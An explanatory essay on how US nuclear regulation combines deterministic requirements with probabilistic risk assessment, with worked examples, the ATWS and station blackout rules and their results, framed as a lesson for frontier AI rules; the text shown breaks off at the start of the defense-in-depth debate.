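# Deterministic requirements and probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear regulation, and what their combination suggests for AI

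## How US reactor rules came to rest on fixed requirements and on calculated risk

The United States regulates the safety of its nuclear power reactors by two methods. Under the older, deterministic method, the regulator specifies accidents that every plant must withstand and the spare equipment, margins and quality of construction it must have. Operators must comply however unlikely those accidents are estimated to be. The newer method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), estimates how often many kinds of accidents would occur and what harm they would do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, gradually brought PRA into its decisions while keeping the fixed requirements.

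According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency traditionally asked what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. It now also asks how likely those failures are and what performance is needed. The NRC calls a decision "risk-informed" when it uses the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) together with other considerations. A "risk-based" decision would rest on the PRA results alone.

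The balance between fixed requirements and calculated risk is still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 changes to its reactor rules. Power Magazine reported that the package includes risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. Governments and companies that write safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar choice about how far an estimate of risk may replace a fixed rule.

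### How a reactor loses cooling

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds by inserting control rods, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. In a large reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, half a percent is still 15 megawatts, enough to boil away the water around the fuel if nobody replaces it.

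Cooling can fail because water escapes through a broken pipe or a stuck-open valve faster than pumps can replace it, or because the pumps stop. Most of the systems that supply cooling water run on electricity, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*, so plants keep emergency diesel generators in case they lose their main power source. Once the fuel is uncovered, it heats up, its metal casing reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and the fuel eventually melts.

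Three barriers lie between the radioactive material and the public. The first is the sealed metal tubes that hold the uranium fuel pellets. The second is the reactor vessel, whose steel walls are 9 to 12 inches thick, together with the cooling-water pipes connected to it. The third is the containment, a reinforced concrete and steel building with walls up to several feet thick. This arrangement follows the principle of defense in depth, which holds that safety should never depend on a single measure, although engineers disagree about the principle's ultimate purpose. The barriers are not fully independent, because a long loss of cooling can melt the tubes, breach the vessel and load the containment with heat and pressure.

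### The early rules

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in a letter that public safety depended on recognizing all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reducing their probability to "an acceptable minimum", and protecting the public by containment and isolation if one happened anyway. Nobody could quantify that minimum because engineers had too little operating experience and no adequate methods for estimating such probabilities, as the NRC's 2025 history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. They instead used pessimistic assumptions meant to bound any real accident.

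Under the method that grew out of this, the regulator chooses a set of design-basis accidents that the plant must be shown to withstand. The best known for the cooling system is a sudden break of the largest pipe. The NRC later tried to relax this requirement but left it unchanged. The designer assumes that the accident has happened and that one component of the safety system has also failed. The second assumption is the single-failure criterion, which designers usually meet by installing two pumps where one would do and powering them from separate electrical supplies.

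The designer must then show a safety margin, the distance between the load or temperature expected in the accident and the one at which something fails. Federal rules of 1974 on emergency cooling built margin into the calculation itself. Analysts had to assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20 percent above the industry standard of the time, and still show that the fuel tubes stayed below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Finally, regulators require quality in materials, manufacture and testing, because a calculation about a pump is of little use if the pump does not match its drawings.

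In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission set out its basic requirements in the General Design Criteria, which form Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). The criteria are short and general. Criterion 1 requires quality standards that match the importance of each component's safety function. Criterion 35 requires an emergency cooling system that works despite a single failure, whether the electricity comes from the grid or from the plant's own generators.

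White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, defines deterministic regulations as those that prescribe methods of assessing safety without considering how probable an event is. This describes the methods accurately, but regulators relied partly on judgments of probability when they chose them. Criterion 14 requires "an extremely low probability" of rupture in the cooling circuit and gives no figure. In *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the policy statement that still governs the subject, the NRC acknowledged that its deterministic approach contains "implied elements of probability". Its example was the rupture of the reactor vessel, which regulators left off the list of design-basis accidents because they considered it too improbable. The single-failure criterion involves a similar judgment, since assuming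 only one failure treats two independent failures as rare enough to neglect. Regulators were already using explicit frequencies for aircraft crashes, tornadoes and floods before 1979.

So the early rules reflected a view of what was likely. The NRC writes in its short history that this view came from experience, test results and expert judgment. The rules included no way to check it. A plant either complied or did not, and nobody had calculated the risk that remained in a plant that complied.

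### What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

PRA estimates that remaining risk by breaking a rare accident, which may never have been recorded, into more common events that engineers can count. The analyst starts with an initiating event, which is anything that disrupts normal operation, such as a burst pipe or the loss of grid power, and estimates its frequency. An event tree then branches at each safety function the plant would need, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

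The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees. A fault tree traces a system's failure down to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of faults when any one of them is enough to cause the failure, which is close to exact when the probabilities are small, and multiplies them when the faults must coincide.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a relief valve sticks open once in 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and cooling water escapes. Either of two high-pressure pumps can replace the lost water on its own. The fault tree for each pump has four branches: the motor does not start (0.004), a valve in the line stays shut (0.003), the pump is out of service for maintenance (0.002), or it has no power (0.001). These probabilities add up to 0.01, so each pump fails once in 100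 demands.

If the pumps failed independently, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. But they have the same manufacturer and maintenance crew, so a single error may disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose such failures account for a tenth of each pump's failures. The probability that a common cause disables both is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the probability that both fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the probability if all failures were independent. If both pumps fail, the operators can still lower the pressure so that a different set of pumps can inject water. In this example, they fail to do so one time in ten.

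| Step in the illustrative sequence | Figure |
|---|---|
| Relief valve sticks open | 0.01 per reactor-year |
| Both high-pressure pumps fail | 0.00108 |
| Operators fail to lower the pressure in time | 0.1 |
| **Core damage by this sequence** | 0.01 × 0.00108 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 in a million per reactor-year |
| Containment fails early or the release bypasses it | 0.1 |
| **Large early release by this sequence** | ≈ 1.1 in 10 million per reactor-year |

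A full PRA does this for every initiating event the analysts can identify. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the total frequency of all sequences that seriously damage the fuel. The large early release frequency (LERF) is the total for those that also release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected.

The plant in the example meets the single-failure criterion, and would still meet it if common causes accounted for half of all pump failures, even though the core damage frequency from this sequence would then be between four and five times higher. The official definition treats several failures from one occurrence as a single failure, but in practice designers applied it to visible links, such as a shared cable, and left hidden ones, such as a repeated maintenance error, to quality assurance. The main technical gain that the NRC claimed for PRA in 1995 was that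 it covers a wider range of initiating events and counts multiple and common-cause failures that the single-failure requirement misses.

A PRA's total includes only the accident sequences that its analysts thought of, and some of its inputs are little better than informed opinion. In the same policy statement, the Commission said that PRA did not yet adequately account for errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one, or for management's influence on human reliability.

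### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

Numerical safety standards were proposed before there was a way to apply them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by weighing the frequency of accidents against their consequences, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1973 the American regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, there was no method for testing a light-water reactor, the ordinary American type, against such a standard until October 1975.

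That month the agency published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied event trees and fault trees to two operating plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They estimated that an accident would melt the core about once in 20,000 reactor-years. That was more often than many engineers had supposed, but the team also found that most such accidents would harm few people outside the plant. The study's ranking of causes was more useful than these estimates. It showed that small leaks, interruptions of normal operation and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had spent so much effort on.

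The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from meteorites and other hazards, and critics attacked both the comparison and the confidence behind it. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group endorsed the method and recommended wider use of it, but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not determine whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also found the executive summary a poor description of the report.

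In January 1979 the Commission accepted these findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. The Commission still let its staff use the study's techniques where the data supported them, but few officials now had reason to base a decision on a PRA.

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close, and coolant drained through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started, but the operators turned the flow down because their instruments led them to believe that the system held too much water. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached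 the public.

This combination of a minor fault, a small leak and human error was close to the type of accident that the Reactor Safety Study had ranked above the large pipe break. The accident therefore raised PRA's standing considerably, and deservedly, as a guide to where designers and regulators should look. It offers less support for PRA's numerical estimates, because the decisive step was the operators' decision to throttle pumps that were working. This was an error of commission, and analysts still had no mature way to model such errors sixteen years after the accident.

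The two main investigations, one by a presidential commission under John Kemeny and the other by an NRC inquiry group under Mitchell Rogovin, recommended wider use of PRA to supplement the traditional analysis. They also recommended that the NRC explain more clearly how safe it meant reactors to be. Fixed requirements grew at the same time. The NRC recorded in its 1985 severe accident policy that existing plants had already made many changes under an action plan that followed the accident. Environmental groups objected that a draft of the policy relied too heavily on PRA, and the Commission revised the text partly in response.

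### How safe is safe enough

The work on safety goals began with the recommendations of the presidential commission (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert committee that advises the NRC, produced the first trial set of goals in 1980. It proposed pairs of numbers, an upper limit beyond which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower figure to aim for, and gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. The Commission, the body of up to five members that heads the NRC, tried out a simpler version from 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

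The 1986 policy has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity and no significant addition to other risks. Two quantitative health objectives give these goals a measure:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
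- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance from 2019 for newer reactor types translates the objectives into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. These are 0.1 percent of the background risks, which are therefore about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 a year for cancer.

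Both objectives concern the risk to an average person. The ACRS had observed that the cancer objective was therefore an individual goal and not a societal one. It doesn't count how many people are affected, so a plant near a city and a plant in a desert can satisfy it equally. The final policy dropped the extra weight that the ACRS had given to mass-casualty accidents. Neither objective covers contaminated land, although NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how large that loss can be.

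The health objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant because the analyst has to model weather, evacuation and doses as well as the accident itself. Simpler measures therefore replaced them for many purposes. The 1983 trial version had included a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on large-scale core melt. The Commission omitted this limit in 1986 but returned to the figure in 1990, when its secretary recorded in the memorandum *SECY-89-102* the Commissioners' view that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year was "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on accident prevention (Chilk, 1990).

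The measure for releases took longer to settle. The 1986 policy had proposed, for further study, that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff found that any definition of "large" at that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 they stopped trying to define one. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, introduced LERF in 1995, and the NRC staff adopted it for judging changes to existing plants, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They chose that value so that a plant below it would meet the objective for prompt deaths. If releases occur at that frequency, the individual risk stays within 5 in 10 million as long as a large early release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying.

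None of these figures became a licensing requirement. According to Chilk, the Commissioners judged the uncertainties in PRA results still too great for that. They also told the staff not to avoid proposing new requirements just because nobody could express their benefit in terms of risk.

### The 1995 policy statement

By the mid-1990s the Lewis review's objection had weakened somewhat. In 1991 the NRC had published NUREG-1150, a much improved study of five plants, and a program begun in 1988 had led most operators to carry out their own PRAs. The quality of these PRAs varied, and the agency used PRA unevenly. In August 1995 the Commission set out a general policy with four points.

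Under the first point, the NRC should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allow, and "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach" and supports defense in depth. Later disputes concern this wording. Under the second, PRA should help to remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements and, where appropriate, support proposals for new ones. Operators must still comply with the existing rules until the NRC revises them, so a favorable calculation does not by itself exempt an operator. Under the third, evaluations should be as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to public review. The fourth allows the NRC to use the safety goals, with due regard to uncertainty, in judging whether to impose new generic requirements on existing plants.

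The word "complements" left much undecided. One commenter on the draft thought it was biased toward deregulation, while another feared an additional layer of rules. The NRC replied that it did not intend to replace defense in depth with PRA and that it wanted to concentrate resources on what matters most for safety. In response to concerns about uncertainty, it said that uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and exists under any regulatory approach, and that PRA often exposes it rather than creating it. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but a decision to shrink a safety margin on the basis of a PRA depends on the PRA being roughly right, while a deterministic rule with a generous margin can be sound even when nobody knows the relevant frequencies. The Commission accepted in 1995 that the operators' existing studies did not provide a complete basis for regulatory decisions, and it did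 not require anyone to perform a PRA.

### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

Whether the NRC can turn a risk finding into a new requirement depends on two legal concepts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires adequate protection of public health and safety but does not define it. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, but it may demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or a much greater likelihood of a known one. It does not presume that a plant that fails to comply with a rule lacks adequate protection, because some rules go beyond what adequate protection requires, and the agency can exempt a plant from a particular rule if other measures achieve that protection.

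The Commission has declined to define adequate protection as a number. As Chilk recorded, it judges adequate protection for each plant and site in light of all its regulations, and it reserves the safety goals for generic questions. The legal minimum therefore rests largely on the fixed requirements. An operator that violates one of them cannot excuse the violation by showing that the plant's core damage frequency is below the benchmark.

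Above that minimum, the NRC can consider cost. During the 1970s the regulator often changed its requirements while plants were under construction, and White cites a Congressional Budget Office study that identified the resulting redesigns as a major source of delay. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits such changes. Before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC must normally show that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The rule exempts measures needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements or to ensure adequate protection. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it might have let the agency weigh cost in deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC rewrote the rule to clarify the second exemption, and the court upheld the new text in 1989.

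PRA is most firmly established in the test of "substantial increase". Under its 1995 guidelines, the NRC screens proposals by how much they would change core damage frequency, and also considers how well the containment would hold. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies. A plant whose estimated frequency is already below 1 in 10,000 cannot achieve a reduction that large, so smaller reductions need a closer argument, which the Commission has said may be qualitative. For proposals that pass, the staff compare costs and benefits. Under the guideline that the Commission adopted for trial use in 1983, which set a value of $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose), a change expected to avert 2,000 person-rem would have justified spending $2 million.

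A low risk estimate therefore makes it harder for the NRC to add a requirement, unless the agency is prepared to say that the requirement is needed for adequate protection. A high estimate can help justify a new rule. Chilk cites the Station Blackout Rule, which requires plants to cope for a time without alternating-current power, as a regulation that goes beyond adequate protection.

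## Failure to shut down and station blackout: risk findings turned into fixed rules

The single-failure criterion does not require designers to consider the loss of a whole safety system. During the 1970s and 1980s, risk estimates drew attention to two accidents that the criterion therefore left out: the control rods failing to enter the core after an ordinary disturbance, and station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power). In response, the NRC issued a prescriptive rule for the first in 1984 and for the second in 1988.

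### The dispute over shutdown systems

Regulators call disturbances that are expected during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater or grid power, anticipated transients. The reactor protection system detects the disturbance and inserts the control rods, which is called a scram. An anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) occurs when the rods fail to go in and the reactor keeps producing power that the plant can no longer carry away.

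The consequences depend on the type of reactor. In a pressurized-water reactor, the more common type in the United States, the cooling water stays liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to separate steam generators. If these boil dry, the pressure in the reactor climbs steeply. Normal pressure is 2,250 pounds per square inch, and NRC staff treated 3,200 as the point beyond which valves might no longer work. Curves from 1983 show plants passing that point in 47 to 100 seconds if the operators do nothing. In a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel, the steam may go into a pool of water inside the containment. In the worse case, the operators have about two minutes to start injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, before the pool gets too hot.

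The regulator raised the problem in the mid-1960s, according to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Through the 1970s, the regulator and the industry answered each other's studies without agreeing on how often a shutdown system fails when it is needed. In 1978, estimates ranged from 3 to 110 failures per million demands, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003). The estimates depended on which failures analysts counted and whether they included experience from naval reactors.

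Around 1983 the average reactor had four automatic scrams a year. At the low estimate of the failure rate, one of them would fail about once in 83,000 reactor-years, and at the high estimate about once in 2,300. The staff's goal was that an ATWS severe enough to threaten the core should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A plant with no extra equipment could therefore come close to the goal or miss it by a factor of more than 40, depending on whose estimate was right. Operating experience could not show which was right, because confirming a failure rate of a few in a million would take hundreds of thousands of demands, and each type of reactor had recorded only about 5,000.

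### Browns Ferry, Salem and the 1984 rule

In June 1980, operators began a routine shutdown of Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and many of the control rods on one side of the core stopped partway in. Water had collected in the piping meant to receive the water that the rod drives expel. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts three failures of the shutdown system during the event.

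In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, a pressurized-water reactor made by Westinghouse. Either of two circuit breakers could cut the power that holds the control rods up, but both stuck. On February 25 an operator shut the reactor down by hand after 30 seconds. No damage followed, but the reactor was at low power and the operators happened to be standing at the right panel. The two breakers provided the redundancy that the single-failure criterion requires, but a common cause disabled both.

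The staff could now estimate failure rates by dividing failures by demands. Westinghouse reactors had one failure in 4,975 demands and boiling-water reactors had one in 5,258. Both rates are about 2 in 10,000, above the top of the 1978 range. A rate based on a single failure is very uncertain, but the optimistic estimate had become hard to defend. At a true rate of 3 in a million, the chance of two failures in the combined demands would have been about 1 in 2,000.

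The NRC considered three proposals, which *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) described for the Commission. The staff originally proposed evaluating each reactor individually to find the improvements it needed. Joseph Hendrie, a former NRC chairman, proposed mainly programs to keep shutdown systems reliable, along with some new hardware. A group of 22 utilities proposed a list of specific equipment for each type and make of reactor. Most of the public comments came from utilities, and the most common was that no rule was needed, but that the utilities' proposal was preferable if there had to be one. The staff adopted the utilities' approach and made it stricter in places. The industry thus preferred the more prescriptive rule, probably because a list of equipment let utilities know what compliance would cost and when it would be complete.

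In June 1984 the Commission issued the rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*, as 10 CFR 50.62. The equipment it requires must be reliable, and most of it must also be independent of the existing shutdown system and different from it in design, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both.

| Reactor | Equipment required by 10 CFR 50.62 |
|---|---|
| All pressurized-water reactors | Separate circuits that start the auxiliary feedwater pumps and stop the turbine automatically |
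| Pressurized-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | In addition, a second scram system that can cut power to the control rods |
| Boiling-water reactors | An alternate system for inserting the rods; automatic shutoff of the recirculation pumps, which lowers power; boron injection equivalent to 86 gallons a minute of a specified solution in a reference vessel |

After Salem, the NRC staff also wanted a second scram system at Westinghouse plants, but the NRC decided in December 1984 not to require it. Westinghouse was then the only make of reactor that did not need a second way of triggering a scram, even though the shutdown system that had just failed at Salem was in a Westinghouse plant. The difference has an engineering basis, because Westinghouse plants have larger relief valves and spend less of each fuel cycle in a state in which a failed scram would raise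 the pressure too far.

### Station blackout

General Design Criterion 17 requires a plant to have two sources of electricity, the grid and its own emergency diesels. Designers assumed that the grid and one diesel would fail together. In a station blackout, the grid and all the diesels fail. Some cooling equipment can still run on steam and battery power, but the batteries run down within hours.

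The 1975 Reactor Safety Study found that blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of the two plants it examined. Diesel generators had also often failed to start or run in tests, and in 1980 the NRC listed blackout as an unresolved safety issue. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, the NRC needed more than a decade to overcome the industry's objections.

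The technical basis for the rule was NUREG-1032, a 1988 staff report that combined the operating record with accident-sequence studies. Between 1968 and 1985, faults at the plants caused a loss of grid power 0.087 times a year on average, and half of these losses lasted less than 18 minutes. Grid failures added 0.018 a year, with a median duration of 36 minutes. Severe weather added 0.009 a year, but the median duration of those losses was four and a half hours.

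Together these rates come to about one loss of grid power in nine years. If a plant has two diesel generators that each work 95 times in 100 and fail independently, both will fail in one of every 400 losses of grid power, so a blackout would happen about once in 3,500 years. Common-cause failures make blackouts more frequent. Most blackouts would be short, so a plant that can survive a few hours without power avoids most of the risk. The studies also showed that the risk varied widely between plants and depended mainly on how many spare generators a plant had, how reliable they were, how often the site lost grid power and how long the power took to return.

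The Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of all alternating current power*, 10 CFR 50.63, requires every plant to be able to cool its core and keep its containment intact through a blackout of a specified duration. The operator derives this duration from those four factors, and the NRC reviews it. A plant may instead rely on an alternate power source, such as a gas turbine. If tests show that this source can supply the shutdown equipment within ten minutes, the operator does not need to analyze how the plant would cope in the meantime.

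### Working out a coping time

Regulatory Guide 1.155, the NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), reduces the risk analysis to lookup tables. Operators may propose a blackout duration different from the one in the tables if they can justify it.

A hypothetical plant has one reactor and two diesel generators, either of which can power the equipment that removes decay heat. The guide puts this arrangement in group C, on a scale from A (most spare capacity) to D (least).

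The operator then estimates how often severe weather will cut off the grid:

f = 0.00013 × (inches of snow a year) + b × (strong tornadoes a year per square mile) + 0.012 × (storms a year with winds of 75 to 124 mph) + c × (hurricanes a year)

The factor b is 72.3 if all the transmission lines share one route and 12.5 if they leave in different directions. The factor c is 0.78 where salt spray can disable the switchyard and zero elsewhere. Suppose an inland site has 30 inches of snow, 0.0001 strong tornadoes per square mile and 0.2 such storms a year, and its lines share one route. Then f = 0.0039 + 0.0072 + 0.0024, or about 0.0135 a year. This puts the site in the third of five severe-weather classes.

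Suppose further that the plant's grid connections are reasonably independent of each other, that the grid itself seldom fails, that winds of 125 mph or more are expected less than once in 1,000 years, and that the plant has no special arrangements for restoring grid power within two hours of a storm. The tables then assign the site to P2, the middle of three groups for off-site power. For a plant with diesel group C, the required coping times in hours are:

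| Off-site power group | Diesel reliability target 0.975 | Diesel reliability target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (most dependable) | 4 | 4 |
| P2 | 4 | 8 |
| P3 (least dependable) | 8 | 16 |

With a diesel reliability target of 0.95, this plant must cope for eight hours. The operator can reduce that to four hours by committing to a target of 0.975. If the transmission lines left by separate routes, f would fall to about 0.0076, the site would move into P1, and the requirement would be four hours under either target.

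The operator must then show that the plant would last that long, based on the capacity of its batteries, water tanks and compressed air and the temperatures in its equipment rooms. The analysis can assume that staff disconnect unneeded loads from the batteries if they can do it in time. An inspector can check all of this without running a PRA, although PRA results determined which factors went into the tables.

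### What the blackout rule achieved

The NRC later compared the rule's results with its expectations in NUREG-1776, the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003).

| Measure | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean core damage frequency from blackout after the rule (4.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year before it) | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| Reduction | 2.6 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 |
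| Plants making modifications | 39 | 72 |
| Cost to industry and the NRC | $61.5 million | About $237 million |
| Public radiation dose averted | 145,000 person-rem | 178,000 person-rem |

The worst plants improved the most. Before the rule, the staff estimated that ten of 100 plants had a core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 from blackout alone. Afterward, none of 108 plants did. The Commission later endorsed 1 in 10,000 as the benchmark for all causes together.

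Nearly all of the extra cost came from 19 additional power supplies that the staff had not foreseen, at an estimated $174 million. Operators had other reasons to buy them. A plant with a spare generator can take a diesel out of service for longer while the reactor runs, and the NRC valued this flexibility at about $50 million. Subtracting that amount from the cost leaves $187 million, or about $1,050 per person-rem averted, close to the 1983 guideline of $1,000. A 1997 staff estimate using another method was $4,750 per person-rem, although a few expensive plants raised the average and about 70 percent of reactors were below $1,000.

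The reduction in core damage frequency is a difference between two calculations. The figures for the period after the rule came from the operators' own PRAs of the early 1990s, which for eight plants used grid failure rates 2 to 39 times lower than the recorded rates. Better evidence comes from the Turkey Point plant in Florida, which added two diesels under the rule. When Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992, water damage made the site's five auxiliary diesels unavailable. About three and a half days later, one of the two original emergency diesels tripped and stayed off for two and a half hours. The NRC concluded that without the two added diesels, the other original one would have carried 19 percent more than its rated load and would most likely have failed.

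### Why the NRC did not set a limit on core damage frequency

The NRC could have told each operator to keep the core damage frequency from ATWS or blackout below some figure and let the operator decide how. For ATWS, uncertainty was a strong argument against this. The calculated risk is roughly the number of scrams needed, times the chance that the shutdown system fails, times the chance that the backup equipment fails. Nobody could agree on the chance that the shutdown system fails, so a plant might have passed or failed depending on which data it used. New equipment reduces the risk whichever estimate is right. The NRC names the uncertainty as a major factor in its decision to adopt the ATWS rule.

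The uncertainty persisted after the rule. An NRC study using data from 1984 to 1995 modeled the Westinghouse shutdown system component by component and estimated a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. Dividing all recorded failures by all recorded demands up to 1995 gave nearly 1 in 10,000. The component study left out the Salem failure because it happened before the study's data began.

A limit would also have been hard to meet. Some plants might have found it too expensive to reach the staff's goal of 1 in 100,000, so the staff did not make it a requirement. The staff forecast that reactors from three of the four manufacturers would miss the goal even with the new equipment.

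Fixed rules were also easier to enforce and administer. An inspector can see whether a plant has a second scram system. To enforce a risk limit, the NRC staff would have had to review a PRA for every plant, and most operators had none at the time. Minogue's paper also argued that a prescriptive rule would spare the industry and the NRC many individual analyses and reduce the staff time spent on an issue that opponents of new plants kept raising in licensing cases.

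Equal treatment was probably one reason for the fixed rules, although the NRC staff argued mainly from efficiency. Under the ATWS rule, operators of the same kind of reactor must install the same kinds of equipment, so none gains from a more optimistic risk analysis. The staff acknowledged in 1983 that plants of one type differ in design and operation, so the same equipment would help some more than others, and that a fixed list would discourage operators from looking for something better. The blackout rule handles differences between plants better, since every operator follows the same method and the required hours vary with the site. Even so, the NRC relied partly on calculated risk to justify the requirement under the backfit rule.

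### What the fixed form missed

Much of the improvement on ATWS came from outside the rule. The Commission had also recommended that operators reduce the number of scrams, and the average fell from about four automatic scrams a year in 1983 to 0.5 by the late 1990s. NRC staff concluded that this drop lowered the risk more than the required backup functions did. The Union of Concerned Scientists goes further and calls the rule "too little, too late", because other measures had already reduced the hazard. Most of the fall in scrams came after 1984, so "already" is too strong for that measure. But the criticism does apply to the rule's narrow scope, since the Commission left both the frequency of scrams and the reliability of the original shutdown system to voluntary programs.

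A rule that lists required equipment also stays the same when the plant changes. A pressurized-water reactor partly limits its own power in an ATWS, because hotter water slows the chain reaction. Utilities later adopted fuel designs for longer operating cycles and higher power, which can weaken this effect for a larger part of each cycle. The same backup equipment then gives less protection, but the plant still complies with the rule. Fuel kept in the reactor longer also bent in ways nobody had predicted, and some control rods inserted slowly or incompletely.

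At boiling-water reactors, the outcome of a failure to shut down still depends heavily on the crew. Most older plants are allowed to keep boron injection systems that the crew must start manually. In the plants' PRAs, estimates of the chance that the crew would fail to do so ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The NRC saw little reason for such a wide range, since the plants had similar designs, procedures and training.

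The blackout rule's weak point was the diesel reliability target. Of 44 plants that had committed to 0.975, only eight met it on average when NRC reviewers counted the time diesels were out of service for maintenance with the reactor running. About 36 met it when that time was left out, as the original guide allowed. A drop from 0.975 to 0.95 could add 1 in 100,000 or more to the core damage frequency at about 60 plants, roughly a third of the average reduction the rule had achieved. Routine start tests also apparently missed important faults. At two plants, the operators' count of recent tests gave a reliability of 0.99 or better, while an estimate based on tests and events that resembled a real emergency was 0.05 to 0.07 lower.

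Some alternate power sources depended on the power they were supposed to replace. At one plant, the breakers that connected the alternate source could not close onto a dead circuit, and incomplete testing had hidden the fault. At another, the blackout generator's supporting equipment drew power from an ordinary plant circuit and would have had to run on batteries alone if that circuit went dead. The reviewers found this after a tornado in 1998 cut off grid power there for 28 hours.

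That outage was also longer than any coping time in the guide, and recovery after a hurricane could take four and a half days. All 108 plants had settled on four or eight hours, which covers a typical blackout but not the worst. The rule also assumed that only one reactor at a site would lose power, as the NRC noted in 2013. Two years earlier, the blackout at Fukushima in Japan had affected several reactors at once and lasted longer than any of these coping times.

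## The case for keeping deterministic requirements once risk can be calculated

By the late 1990s most operators had a PRA, which the NRC could use to estimate how much risk each fixed requirement removed. By these estimates, some requirements removed very little. Engineers disagreed about whether these were still worth keeping because they had different views of the purpose of defense in depth.

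The ACRS set the terms of the debate in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, a May 1999 letter to the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson. The committee complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had delayed changes supported by risk analysis, such as new limits on leakage from steam generator tubes and lighter quality assurance for less important equipment. In an accompanying paper, J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers, all of the ACRS, also took seriously the opposite worry, that risk-informed regulation could undermine defense in depth.

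### Structuralists and rationalists

In the structuralist view, defense in depth is a requirement in its own right. The designer repeatedly asks what happens if a given barrier or safety feature fails, and the answers are written into the regulations. A plant must balance preventing accidents, stopping them early and mitigating their consequences. It therefore needs a containment and an emergency plan, no matter how improbable the accidents that would require them.

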